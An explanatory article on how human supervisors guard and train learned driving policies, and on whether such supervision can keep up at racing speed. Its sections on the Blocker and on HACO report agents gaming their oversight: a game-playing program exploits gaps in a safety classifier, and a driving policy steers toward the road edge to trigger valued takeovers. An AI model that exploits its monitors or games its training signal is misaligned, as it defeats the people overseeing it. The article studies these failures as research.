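# Human supervision of learned driving policies and its limits at racing speed

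## What a human supervisor of a learned driving policy does

A human supervisor of a learned driving policy watches the software drive a car and takes over when the driving looks unsafe. Researchers rely on this supervision when they train driving software on real vehicles, because the software drives badly at first, and companies rely on it when they test prototypes on public roads. Some groups have also used it with miniature and full-size race cars. Supervision is harder in racing than in ordinary driving because a race car runs near the limit of its tyres' grip, so errors grow quickly and the supervisor has little time to see them and act.

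### Learned policies and why they crash in training

In robotics, a policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. A driving policy takes sensor readings and returns a steering angle and usually a speed. A learned policy is stored in the adjustable numbers of a neural network, which a training procedure sets from data or experience. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, trained a small network for F1TENTH, a research platform of 1/10-scale autonomous race cars. Ten times a second, the network took 20 distance readings from a laser scanner and returned a steering angle, while the car's speed stayed constant.

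There are two main ways to train such a network. In imitation learning an expert drives, the researchers record what the expert saw and did, and the network learns to reproduce the expert's actions. In reinforcement learning there is no expert to copy. The policy tries actions, a formula scores the outcome with a number (the reward), and the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher scores. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, who trained a full-size car this way, look for the policy that makes the following sum as large as possible on average:

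$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first step, $r_2$ for the second and so on, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The reward was forward speed, and a run ended when the human supervisor took over, so a policy scored well by driving a long way without a takeover.

Imitation is the safer of the two at first. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, expect a policy copied from a human to start out much safer than a random one. But the copy is never exact, and any deviation from the human can lead to an unsafe action. Kendall and colleagues add that nobody can collect expert examples for every situation a car may meet. Further training by reinforcement can also reintroduce dangerous behaviour.

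Reinforcement learning has a deeper problem because the policy has to make mistakes to learn. Training normally begins with random numbers in the network, so the first policy steers more or less at random. On the 250-metre stretch of road that Kendall and colleagues used, a random policy averaged 7.35 metres between takeovers, and one that drove straight averaged 22.7. The training procedure then deliberately adds noise to the policy's choices so that the car tries actions it would otherwise never try, and some of these have to be bad. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a policy with no prior knowledge will not avoid a disastrous action until it has taken that action, or one like it, and received the penalty. It may repeat the action even after a penalty. In their experiments with the video game Pong, they gave a program large penalties for entering a forbidden zone but did not block it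 from going there. The program kept returning at a low rate, because the effect of the penalties faded once it had stopped making the mistake.

The usual way to avoid crashing the real car during training is to train the policy in a simulator and then transfer it to the car. But the simulated car never behaves quite like the real one, and simulator-trained policies often drive worse in reality. Many of them are also not very safe to begin with. In the doctoral thesis *Accelerating Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Racing*, Evans (2023) collected the safety records of learned F1TENTH policies and found crashes in almost all of them. One method's policies completed between 1.4 and 2.1 laps before crashing, and another's completed up to 3.5. Training on the real car therefore requires some way to prevent crashes, and the simplest is a human supervisor.

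### One supervised run

Kendall and colleagues did their runs on a private road in a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg. The car had one camera on the roof and extra motors that let a computer work the brake and steering. A safety driver, meaning a human supervisor who sits in the car with working controls, was in charge throughout.

The safety driver starts each episode as either training, in which the policy drives with added noise and learns from the episode, or testing, in which it drives without the noise and does not learn. The policy reads the camera image, the speed and the steering angle, and returns a steering command and a target speed. The driver watches and takes over when the car leaves its lane and gets into a position from which the policy will not recover. The driver can take over by braking, steering, using the throttle, switching the automation off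 or pressing an emergency stop. Any of these actions disconnects the policy and ends the episode, as does exceeding 10 km/h. The driver then returns the car to the centre of the lane, which takes about ten seconds, while the computer updates the policy, which takes about 25 seconds. After the update, the driver hands the car back for the next episode.

The noise makes the driver's job harder, so Kendall and colleagues had to tune it with that in mind. A person can more easily anticipate noise that stays small and returns quickly to zero, but larger noise exposes the policy to more of what can happen on the road.

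A driver may take over even when the policy is driving well, so a count of takeovers is not a count of errors. Sometimes the driver had to stop because other people wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues therefore gave the driver an "undo" command, which discards the episode and restores the policy as it was before the episode. In an intervention, the human supervisor takes control or stops the car. A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual control, whatever its cause, including the planned end of a test or a rest break. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme, found "disengagement" so ambiguous that it explained the problem in its guidance for test drivers and then stopped using the term (AVSC, 2019).

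The hard part of supervising a run is judging when to take over. Kendall and colleagues describe the driver as intervening when the car enters an "unrecoverable position", which must mean unrecoverable for the policy, since the driver then recovers it. The driver needs the car to be in a recoverable state, meaning a position, heading and speed from which some sequence of controls still avoids a crash. Saunders and colleagues call a disaster "locally avoidable" if a correction just beforehand can prevent it, and they note that driving also contains disasters that a late correction cannot prevent. Waiting to see whether the policy recovers is therefore risky, and it may not help training either. Kendall and colleagues found that ending episodes conservatively in their simulator produced a better policy.

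In mathematical descriptions all of this shrinks to a switch. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, who trained an unmanned ground vehicle with human help, write the action that reaches the vehicle as

$$a_b = I(s,a)\,a_h + (1 - I(s,a))\,a_n$$

where $a_n$ is the policy's action, $a_h$ is the human's, and $I$, which depends on the situation $s$ and the proposed action $a$, is 1 when the human intervenes and 0 otherwise. The formula has no room for delay. It describes a human who replaces the policy's action before that action has any effect. Saunders and colleagues could arrange exactly this in video games, which they slowed down for the human's benefit. In a car the safety driver usually finds out what the policy has chosen by seeing or feeling the car do it, so the correction comes some way behind the error.

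### Guard, teacher and fallback

A human supervisor can do quite different jobs from the same seat, and the case for or against human supervision depends on which of them the supervisor is doing.

During training, the supervisor protects the car and the people near it while the policy still drives badly. Kendall and colleagues' safety driver did little else. The takeover gave the training procedure a useful measure of how far the car had driven, but the driver's steering back to the lane was not part of the episode.

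A supervisor also teaches the policy when the corrections are used as training data. At each intervention, Li and colleagues record what the policy was about to do and what the human did instead. They train a value estimate towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the policy's, so that the policy learns to prefer the human's choice. The human does most of the driving at first, and intervenes less as the policy comes to resemble the human. Using one person as both guard and teacher is efficient but tiring, and Li and colleagues count the burden on the expert among the main problems of such methods.

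A supervisor can also teach without guarding. In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an older method of imitation learning, the policy drives and the human only supplies the action that would have been right. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, points out that this cannot guarantee safety, because the human never has direct control and the policy may reach situations it has not encountered before. Most newer methods put the human in control, and they generally rely on that person to watch the policy, decide when to intervene and make the corrections. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning on physical systems, a second learned program decides when to intervene and makes the corrections, so software does part of the teaching, but a human can still step in from outside as a guard.

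A person serves as the fallback once the system is deployed, after its developers have declared it fit to drive. SAE, the engineering association whose levels of driving automation most regulators use as a reference, places this role at Level 3, where the system does all of the driving under certain conditions and a person must take over on request. FAME's *In-vehicle fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, gives a typical example. A Level 3 system built for congested motorways encounters emergency workers directing traffic off at an exit. It issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat takes over the driving.

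A guard gets no such request and has to notice the error unaided. AVSC makes the same distinction between the test driver of a prototype and the "fallback-ready user" of a Level 3 system. It lists two duties for the test driver, anticipating a failure and controlling the vehicle during one. It wants people who expect the system to fail, and it warns that the work gets harder as the technology improves, because the driver must stay vigilant for longer when errors are rare. For early tests, it recommends at least two people on board so that one can attend only to safety.

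### Inside the car or outside it

A human supervisor can work from outside the car, using a radio transmitter, a stop button or a teleoperation link (video and controls over a network). In *Automated Driving Roles*, an online glossary of terms from laws and standards around the world, a safety driver normally occupies a driving position and can take over the whole driving task, while a safety operator may monitor or intervene from another position or remotely. Among the remote roles, a remote driver does at least part of the driving, a remote assistant advises a system that continues to drive itself, and a remote monitor only observes. The labels vary by jurisdiction. Singapore's rules distinguish safety drivers from safety operators, while California's use the terms "test driver" and "remote driver". "Remote supervision" can therefore mean anything from full control to observation alone,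 but a supervisor must be able to override the policy or stop the car to prevent crashes.

The safety driver has the full set of controls and can feel the car begin to slide or turn, but may be hurt in a crash. A remote operator is out of danger, but sees the car from a distance or through a camera and may have only a stop button. Any delay in the link adds to the operator's reaction time. A 1/10-scale car needs a remote operator because it is too small to carry a person. Formal guidance has favoured the safety driver. SAE's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) covers only test drivers inside the vehicle, on the grounds that too little was known about remote test drivers to give even preliminary advice.

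### The two criticisms

Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), in *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*, call human supervision a naive approach to safety and object to it on two grounds. They write that a human in the loop "does not achieve the aim of autonomy", because the system still requires a human. They add that a human has difficulty ensuring that the car "behaves correctly at high speeds". In a table of safety methods, they list one advantage of human intervention, that it needs no calculation, and one limitation, that it is inherently not autonomous.

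The paper makes both criticisms in a few sentences of a review of alternatives, before turning to its main subject, an automatic supervisor (software that checks each action of the policy and replaces unsafe ones). The experiments tested that software and the policies trained with it in the F1TENTH simulator at up to 6 m/s. They did not test a human supervisor at any speed, so the paper asserts both criticisms without experimental evidence. Its cited examples do not provide that evidence either. For human supervision in full-size racing, it cites Kendall and colleagues, whose Twizy followed a lane at no more than 10 km/h and did not race.

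Saunders and colleagues made the point about speed before the 2023 paper. Their method requires an environment that moves slowly enough for a human to intervene, which in their view rules out real-world tasks that are intrinsically high-speed. They did not test this either. They could slow their games down, but they warned that slowing a task may make the learning too slow to be useful. On a track, the task can be slowed only by driving slowly, which defeats the purpose of racing. The origin of the complaint about autonomy is less clear. In the 2022 paper, Evans and colleagues judged Kendall's use of a safety driver differently. They said it helped to show that training on a real vehicle was viable, but that the safety system was simplistic.

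Both criticisms, as worded, leave the supervisor's role unspecified. A car that still needs a human fallback after training is not fully autonomous in any ordinary sense. A guard who leaves when training ends is a different case, and Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht remove their software supervisor before they test the trained policy. The criticism about speed could apply to a guard, a teacher or a fallback, but it combines two claims that need separate evidence: that a person cannot tell soon enough that a fast car is going wrong, and that a person who can tell cannot act soon enough to save it.

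## How interventions train a driving policy

When a human supervisor takes over from a learned policy, the takeover is evidence that the policy was driving badly. If the supervisor then drives for a few seconds, that driving is also an example of what the policy should have done. Some methods use only the evidence of failure, treating the intervention as a reward signal, while others use only the example, treating it as a demonstration. More recent methods combine the two, and some also discourage behavior that provokes interventions.

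### Takeovers as a reward signal

Kendall and colleagues used only the fact that the safety driver had taken over. They rewarded the Twizy for forward speed, so the value of a position on the road is roughly the distance the car will cover from there before the driver steps in. They did not reward it for staying near the centre of the lane, because that requires software that finds the lane, and they thought a policy trained that way could be no better than the human intuition behind the reward formula.

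The takeover affects the policy through a second network. The algorithm, called deep deterministic policy gradients, trains the policy together with a critic, which estimates the total discounted reward $Q(s,a)$ that will follow if the car takes action $a$ in situation $s$. For every recorded step, the training procedure compares the critic's estimate with

$$r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

and adjusts the critic to shrink the difference. Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next situation, $\pi(s')$ is the policy's action there, and $d$ is 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 if it went on. A takeover carries no penalty of its own. It sets $d$ to 1, which removes all the reward that the car would have earned by driving on, so the critic comes to give low values to actions that lead up to takeovers. The procedure then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values.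 Kendall and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one, and a reward thirty steps ahead for about 4%. A takeover therefore lowers the value mainly of the last twenty or thirty steps before it, and an earlier error goes almost unnoticed.

This scheme counts the end of every episode as a failure of the policy, so the driver needs the "undo" command. Without it, a stop for another road user would lower the critic's value estimate for whatever the car was doing at the time, even if it was driving well.

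The exploration noise, which the researchers had to balance against the driver's comfort, follows the rule

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \theta(\mu - x_t) + \sigma\epsilon_t$$

where $x_t$ is the amount added to the policy's command at step $t$ and $\epsilon_t$ is a fresh random draw. The number $\sigma$ sets the size of the draws, and $\theta$ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average $\mu$. Each value starts from the one before, so the car wanders more than it twitches. The driver's comfort calls for a large $\theta$ and a small $\sigma$, and exploration for a larger $\sigma$. Kendall and colleagues settled on $\theta = 0.6$ and $\sigma = 0.4$ in a simulator, where the policy reliably learned to follow a lane within ten episodes, and then adjusted the noise again for the Twizy.

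Two versions of the policy were tested on the real car. One worked directly from camera pixels, while the other used images compressed by a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to reduce an image to a few numbers from which it can rebuild the picture). The pixel version trained for 35 episodes, which took 37 minutes and covered 298.8 metres. It averaged about 8.5 metres per episode, so the driver had to put the car back in its lane every few metres. In the test, it needed one takeover and averaged 143.2 metres per disengagement. The version with compressed images trained for only 11 episodes, over 15 minutes and 195.5 metres, and then drove the 250-metre route without a takeover.

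The result shows little more than that a real car can quickly learn to follow a lane from takeovers and speed alone. Kendall and colleagues report the best run of each version, and they trained and tested on the same stretch of road. Compressing the image made little difference in the simulator but greatly improved the car's driving, perhaps because images of a real road are richer, as they suggest, or partly because of luck. They also point out that a policy rewarded only for distance may learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, and that the signal weakens as the policy improves and takeovers become rare.

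A later method, RLIF, uses interventions as a more direct training signal. According to *UniIntervene++*, it assigns a negative reward when an intervention begins and trains the policy on that reward with ordinary reinforcement learning. Unlike methods that copy the supervisor's driving after the takeover, RLIF does not need that driving to be close to ideal.

### A classifier that copies the supervisor's blocks

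Kendall's safety driver had to stay throughout training. Saunders and colleagues tried to let the human leave after a few hours by training a separate network to make the same interventions.

A human first watches a slowed-down video game frame by frame and sees each action the game-playing program proposes. If the action would cause a disaster, the human blocks it, the game receives a safe action instead, and the program receives a penalty. The computer records every situation, the proposed action, and whether the human blocked it. After about four and a half hours, the researchers pause the game and train an image classifier, called the Blocker, on these records. They set its threshold so that it blocks too much rather than too little. The Blocker then replaces the human and supervises the program at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It is never removed, because the program never quite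 stops proposing disastrous actions.

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on three Atari games, with two of the researchers supervising. In Pong the program had to stay out of a zone near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The scheme prevented every disaster in both games, while programs without supervision caused more than ten thousand in each. The Pong Blocker also worked on programs it had not trained with, including one the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

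Road Runner was harder. The disaster there was losing a life on the first level, which can happen in many ways. The program could gain from it, because dying at the right moment makes the game repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The first Blocker worked until, after 16 million frames, the program learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it. The Blocker apparently failed to recognise this position because it looked too unlike the training examples. The death rate rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without supervision. A few wrong labels had left gaps that the program could find by random search and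 exploit.

The human hours depend on how rare the disasters are. Saunders and colleagues estimate them as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time the human needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of disasters that the Blocker needs as examples, and $\rho$ is the number of observations that go by for each disaster. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the program had learned to stay out of the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had they started with a program that was already that careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For a game with more rooms to explore, Montezuma's Revenge, they put the human's work at a year or more.

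The natural precaution in driving is to start from a policy that already drives fairly well, but the better it drives, the longer the human must watch to collect enough errors. Saunders and colleagues suggest using programs that seek out disasters early, which is harmless in Pong but would be dangerous with a real car. Their Blocker could also replace a blocked action with a fixed one chosen by the human, or make the program choose again, but no single action is safe everywhere for a car. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes an alternative by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, who trained a classifier on human input to detect unsafe states. When it detected one, it handed control to a safe policy trained beforehand on human demonstrations.

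### Corrections as demonstrations

Imitation learning can use what Kendall's scheme discards, the supervisor's steering after the takeover.

The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, trains a policy on recordings of an expert's driving. Its weakness is that small errors compound. When the policy drifts a little off the expert's line, it reaches a position the expert never visited, has no example to follow there, and makes a larger error. DAgger addresses this by having the human supply the right action while the policy drives, which produces examples at the positions the policy itself reaches. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes the general version. At each step, the car carries out the human's action with probability $\beta$ and the policy's action otherwise, but it records the human's action either way. After each round of driving, the researchers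 add the new examples to all the old ones and retrain the policy, usually lowering $\beta$ from round to round. The method reduces to behavioural cloning at $\beta = 1$, where the human does all the driving, and the human never controls the car at $\beta = 0$.

Kelly and colleagues argue that this arrangement suits software experts better than human ones. People steer by feedback: they turn the wheel, see what the car does and correct. With $\beta = 0$ the wheel has no effect, and with values between 0 and 1 it works only some of the time, which feels like lag. People respond to lag by overcorrecting, as pilots sometimes do when they try to steady an aircraft and make it oscillate. The human then records worse actions and may even destabilise a car that the human or the policy could have controlled alone. Choosing a better $\beta$ does not obviously help, since a high value makes training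 safer but may leave the final policy with the weakness of behavioural cloning.

Their alternative, human-gated DAgger or HG-DAgger, gives the human complete control between takeover and handback. The car follows the rule

$$\pi(x) = g(x)\,\pi_H(x) + (1-g(x))\,\pi_N(o)$$

where $\pi_H$ is the human, $\pi_N$ is the policy in training (the "novice"), $x$ is the full situation and $o$ is the part of it that the policy's sensors capture. The gate $g(x)$ switches between human and policy as $I$ does in the formula of Li, Wang and colleagues, but it depends only on the situation, so the human can wait to see where the car has got to and does not have to know what the policy will do next. It becomes 1 when the car enters a situation that the human considers unsafe. The human then steers back to a safe and stable one and returns control.

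The computer adds examples to the training set only while the human drives. Each example pairs the policy's observation with the human's action. The training set starts with ordinary demonstrations, and the policy then learns from the human's recoveries how to return to the demonstrated line after straying from it.

The computer also records how uncertain the policy was at the moment of each takeover. Kelly and colleagues build the policy as an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and measure its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs disagree. They calculate the variance of each output across the ensemble, then take the square root of the sum of the squared variances. The threshold $\tau$ is the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers, since those came from a policy closest to the finished one. When doubt exceeds $\tau$, the policy is in the sort of situation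 in which a human would have stepped in.

To test the threshold, Kelly and colleagues started a trained policy in simulated situations that looked similar but lay on either side of it. The policy crashed 0.6 times per kilometre when it started below the threshold and 7.5 times when it started above, while road departures rose from 0.6 to 12.1 per kilometre. The threshold is a useful by-product of training because it could eventually be used to determine when a car should hand over to a more cautious controller. Kelly and colleagues proposed this use but did not test it.

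The driving task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. All three methods began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 of the human's actions, and the researchers refined it in five rounds of up to 2,000 more actions. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had more control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had made the human's examples worse.

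They then repeated the comparison on a real car, an MG GS, with a simulated road and obstacles. One person, who could see these on a display, supervised the policy from a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a separate safety driver watched over the car. The test compared the three policies on five arrangements of obstacles, over roughly a kilometre of driving each. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one of each, and the HG-DAgger policy had neither. The HG-DAgger policy's distribution of steering angles was also 21.1% closer to the human's than the DAgger policy's was. Kelly and colleagues warn that there is too little data for statistical significance and treat the test as a reason to try the method further. That caution is right, because the DAgger and HG-DAgger policies differed by only one collision and one road departure.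 They add that the method does not suit tasks in which the human cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it.

### When the supervisor does nothing

HG-DAgger leaves most of the driving out of the training set. If a supervisor watches a car for a minute and corrects it for three seconds, the method learns only from those three seconds, even though the supervisor also judged the driving in the other 57 good enough to leave alone.

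Expert Intervention Learning (Spencer et al., 2020) uses that judgement. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) explains how it differs from HG-DAgger. Both methods train the policy to imitate the human's actions during an intervention. Expert Intervention Learning also lowers the estimated value of the actions that the human interrupted. Its policy always picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it learns to avoid those actions. The method then trains the policy to imitate its own actions from the stretches without an intervention, on the assumption that the human approved of them.

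Just before a takeover, the car may already be going wrong, and copying the policy's actions from those moments would teach it to repeat the error. The method therefore needs a setting to determine which of the policy's actions led to the takeover and which were fine. Peng and colleagues object that this setting needs careful tuning. They also object to imitating a half-trained policy step by step, because its small errors may accumulate as they do in behavioural cloning. Spencer and colleagues tried the method on a simple task in which a small racing robot had to get round a rectangular track without a collision.

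Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, go further and model how interventions come about. If a program can predict when a person would step in, it can learn about the quality of the situation and of the action both when the person steps in and when they hold back. They report that a handful of interventions was enough to train a policy in simulations and on a real robot arm, but they did not test the method on a car.

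When the supervisor doesn't intervene, the training procedure takes this as a sign that the car is driving well. If the supervisor missed a mistake because their attention lapsed, the policy is trained on a wrong example.

### Making interventions costly

A policy can also learn to exploit its supervisor, as Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) found while developing HACO in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*. HACO trains a policy in a driving simulator without a reward formula, so everything the policy learns about good driving comes from the human. A person sits at a steering wheel, watches the policy drive and presses a paddle to take over. HACO raises the estimated value of the human's action and lowers that of the action it replaced. It also passes these values back to earlier actions, so that an action gains value if it leads to situations in which the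 human drove well.

The flaw is that the car's most reliable way to reach these valued situations is to get into trouble. If the policy steers toward the edge of the road, the human takes over and the valued driving begins. A version tested without a remedy for this flaw drove straight for the boundary and completed none of its test drives.

HACO therefore charges the policy for each takeover. The policy maximises

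$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{int}(s,a)\,\big]$$

where $Q$ is the value learned from the human's preferences and $\mathcal{H}$ rewards variety in the policy's actions, so that it explores whatever the human permits. $Q^{int}$ is the expected future cost of interventions. The cost of one intervention is

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n \cdot a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

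which compares the direction of the policy's action $a_n$ with that of the human's action $a_h$, treating each as a vector of steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two agree in direction and 2 if they are opposite. HACO charges it only at the first step of a takeover.

The cost is graded because people intervene late. By the time the human presses the paddle, the policy may already be steering out of trouble, and a flat cost would penalize that correction. With a flat cost of 1, the policy learned to stay at the starting point.

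The main experiment used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. Training took about 50 minutes, and the human drove for 27% of the steps. The researchers then tested each policy, without a supervisor, on 50 scenes not used in its training. The table compares the result with some of the alternatives. "Penalised reinforcement learning" is a standard algorithm (soft actor-critic) with a reward formula that subtracts points for collisions. Intervention Weighted Regression is an imitation method that gives extra weight to the human's corrections.

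| Method | Training steps | Safety violations in training | Success rate in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised reinforcement learning | 1,000,000 | about 2,770 | 82% |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 | none (recorded data) | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| Human driver | – | – | 98% |

HACO matched the success rate of penalised reinforcement learning with about a thirtieth of the driving and about a hundredth of the violations. This is the strongest evidence in these experiments that a supervisor can make training both safer and faster, though it comes from a simulator. In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO trained for 8,000 steps and a standard algorithm for 500,000. Both policies succeeded in only 35% of the tests, but HACO's had fewer safety violations (11.8 against 80.8).

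HG-DAgger's poor result should be interpreted with some caution, because the researchers ran it only once, for lack of human time, and ran HACO three times. One person supervised each experiment. The task was also much harder than the original, in which Kelly's policy received a handful of measurements and passed stationary cars. The MetaDrive policy received 240 distance readings and had to deal with moving traffic. Li, Peng and Zhou think HG-DAgger failed because the few important corrections were lost among the other demonstrations, and Intervention Weighted Regression's better result fits that explanation.

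Two of HACO's three creators later continued this work outside the simulator. Peng and colleagues' method, PVP4Real, controls a robot that acts five times a second. It has no separate penalty for takeovers. At each intervention, it trains the value estimate as Li, Wang and colleagues did for their unmanned ground vehicle, towards +1 for the human's action and −1 for the policy's. A second rule, the critic's update from Kendall's algorithm without the reward, spreads these values to the steps before and after, including those without an intervention. This replaces the setting in Expert Intervention Learning that separates good actions from bad. A third rule pulls the policy directly towards the human's actions. The method also draws equal numbers of examples from steps with and without an intervention, so that the corrections still influence training.

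In MetaDrive, PVP4Real completed more of the task than HACO or Expert Intervention Learning and needed less intervention. The supervisor in this comparison was a trained policy with a success rate of about 80%, which took over whenever it assigned the learner's action too low a probability. Unlike a person, it never tires and always applies the same threshold, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the methods would rank under human supervision.

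In the tests on real robots, the supervisors were people. A four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive down a 20-metre corridor from camera and depth images, starting from an untrained network. The human supervised it for 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes, and the whole session took less than fifteen. The robot then drove the empty corridor in all 20 trials, passed stationary obstacles in 85% of trials and a walking person in 90%, and made every emergency stop. Behavioural cloning with a similar number of human demonstrations succeeded in 25%, 50%, 45% and 60% of trials on the same four tests. Peng and colleagues noticed that the cloned policy tended to get stuck in unfamiliar positions, such as facing a wall, as one would expect if its training data contained no recoveries. In a second task, a four-legged robot had to follow a person who made sharp turns that nobody had demonstrated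 in training. PVP4Real succeeded in every trial and cloning in none. Both robots move at about walking pace. Peng and colleagues compared PVP4Real only with cloning on them, so the results show that it works on real hardware but not that it outperforms its closest rivals there.

### How far to trust the corrections

Peng and colleagues assume that the human's actions are optimal and that the policy should reproduce them. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested how good such corrections are. Eight people who knew how to teleoperate robots supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and tended to intervene when it stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as judged by a reference estimate of the best achievable result. The tasks did not involve driving, and drivers may well do better at a skill they practise every day, but the result is a reason to treat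 corrections as advice rather than as optimal actions.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, had already built that idea into a driving method, Hug-DRL. It uses a reward formula as well as a human. The human takes over by turning the wheel more than five degrees and gives control back by holding it still for 0.2 seconds. Afterwards the training procedure pulls the policy towards the human's action with a weight of

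$$\omega = \lambda^k\,\big\{\max\big[\exp\big(Q(s,a)-Q(s,\pi(s))\big),\,1\big]-1\big\}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's estimate for the human's action and $Q(s,\pi(s))$ its estimate for what the policy would do. If the human's action looks no better than the policy's, the weight is zero and the procedure does not imitate it. If it looks much better, the weight grows quickly. The factor $\lambda^k$, with $\lambda$ slightly below 1 and $k$ the number of the episode, reduces the human's influence as training goes on. The obvious worry is that the critic, which judges the human, is itself only half trained early on, when the human's help matters most.

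Forty people took part in experiments in a driving simulator, where the car had to change lanes and overtake. The finished Hug-DRL policy completed every test in five new scenarios. DAgger and an otherwise identical algorithm without human help each completed 84.6%. Two other methods with human help did worse than the algorithm without it. One gave corrections a fixed weight and completed 65.3%, and the other used them to train the critic but not the policy and completed 76.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest that bad human actions had disturbed the learning. The percentages look like fractions of 26 test drives. If so, only two drives separate some of the methods, and the ranking in the middle is uncertain. Human help did not always improve the final policy, even though all three methods with human help had learned faster in training.

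The Hug-DRL experiments also varied how much and how well people supervised. Participants watched throughout in one condition and watched only 30 of every 100 episodes in the other, with the screens switched off for the rest. The final rewards reached the same level, and participants found the second arrangement less tiring. In HACO, by contrast, the success rate fell from 83% to 40% when the supervisor took over less often and for longer each time, though this result comes from a single run. The two results are compatible because Hug-DRL can learn from a reward formula while nobody is watching, whereas HACO learns only from the human.

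The evidence that the method does not need skilled supervisors is weaker. Wu and colleagues draw this conclusion because they found no significant difference between participants who had practised in the simulator for half an hour and those who had not. But the average training reward was −0.21 with practised participants and −0.48 with unpractised ones ($p = 0.11$). With so few people in each group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

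In a follow-up, *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021) used the same comparison of values to choose which past steps to train on. Their method draws a human correction from memory more often if the critic rates it well above the policy's own choice. The reward also includes a penalty for situations in which the human intervened. To reduce the human's workload, they trained a model of the participant's behaviour that could supply the guidance instead. They report that learning became more than seven times as efficient on their task.

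Such weights can filter out a correction that is worse than the policy's action, but they do not remove a bias shared by all the corrections. Li, Peng and Zhou noticed such a bias in HACO. The human usually rescued the car by slowing it down, and the trained policy drove more slowly than policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and gave way at junctions more often than necessary. This is a mild fault in city traffic, but on a race track the car would lose time at every corner where the supervisor had been nervous.

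## Why dependence on a supervisor conflicts with full autonomy

Evans and colleagues explain the complaint about autonomy only briefly, remarking that a human is "inherently required". That phrase fits at least four complaints, each with different replies and evidence. A system that needs a person may fail the definition of autonomy. A supervised test may measure the supervisor as well as the policy. Interventions during training may keep the policy from learning where its errors lead. Finally, somebody has to spend their working hours watching each car.

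### Who must respond when the system fails

*J3016* (2021), SAE International's document on the levels of driving automation, is the usual reference for defining full autonomy. It separates the dynamic driving task from the fallback. The dynamic driving task is what a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, controlling speed, and watching and reacting to the road, but not choosing the destination. The fallback is the response when a relevant part of the system fails or the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. Whoever performs the fallback either drives on or brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over to the shoulder. The levels depend on both jobs because a system that can do all of the normal driving may still be unable to handle its own failures.

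| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who watches the road | Who responds to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person |
| 1 | Person, while the system either steers or controls speed | Person | Person, at once |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed, person does the rest | Person | Person, at once |
| 3 | System, under set conditions | System | Person, usually on request |
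| 4 | System, under set conditions | System | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a person could drive | System | System |

According to FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), Level 3 depends on a person being available to take over, and the higher levels do not. A system that relies on a human fallback therefore cannot be Level 4 or 5.

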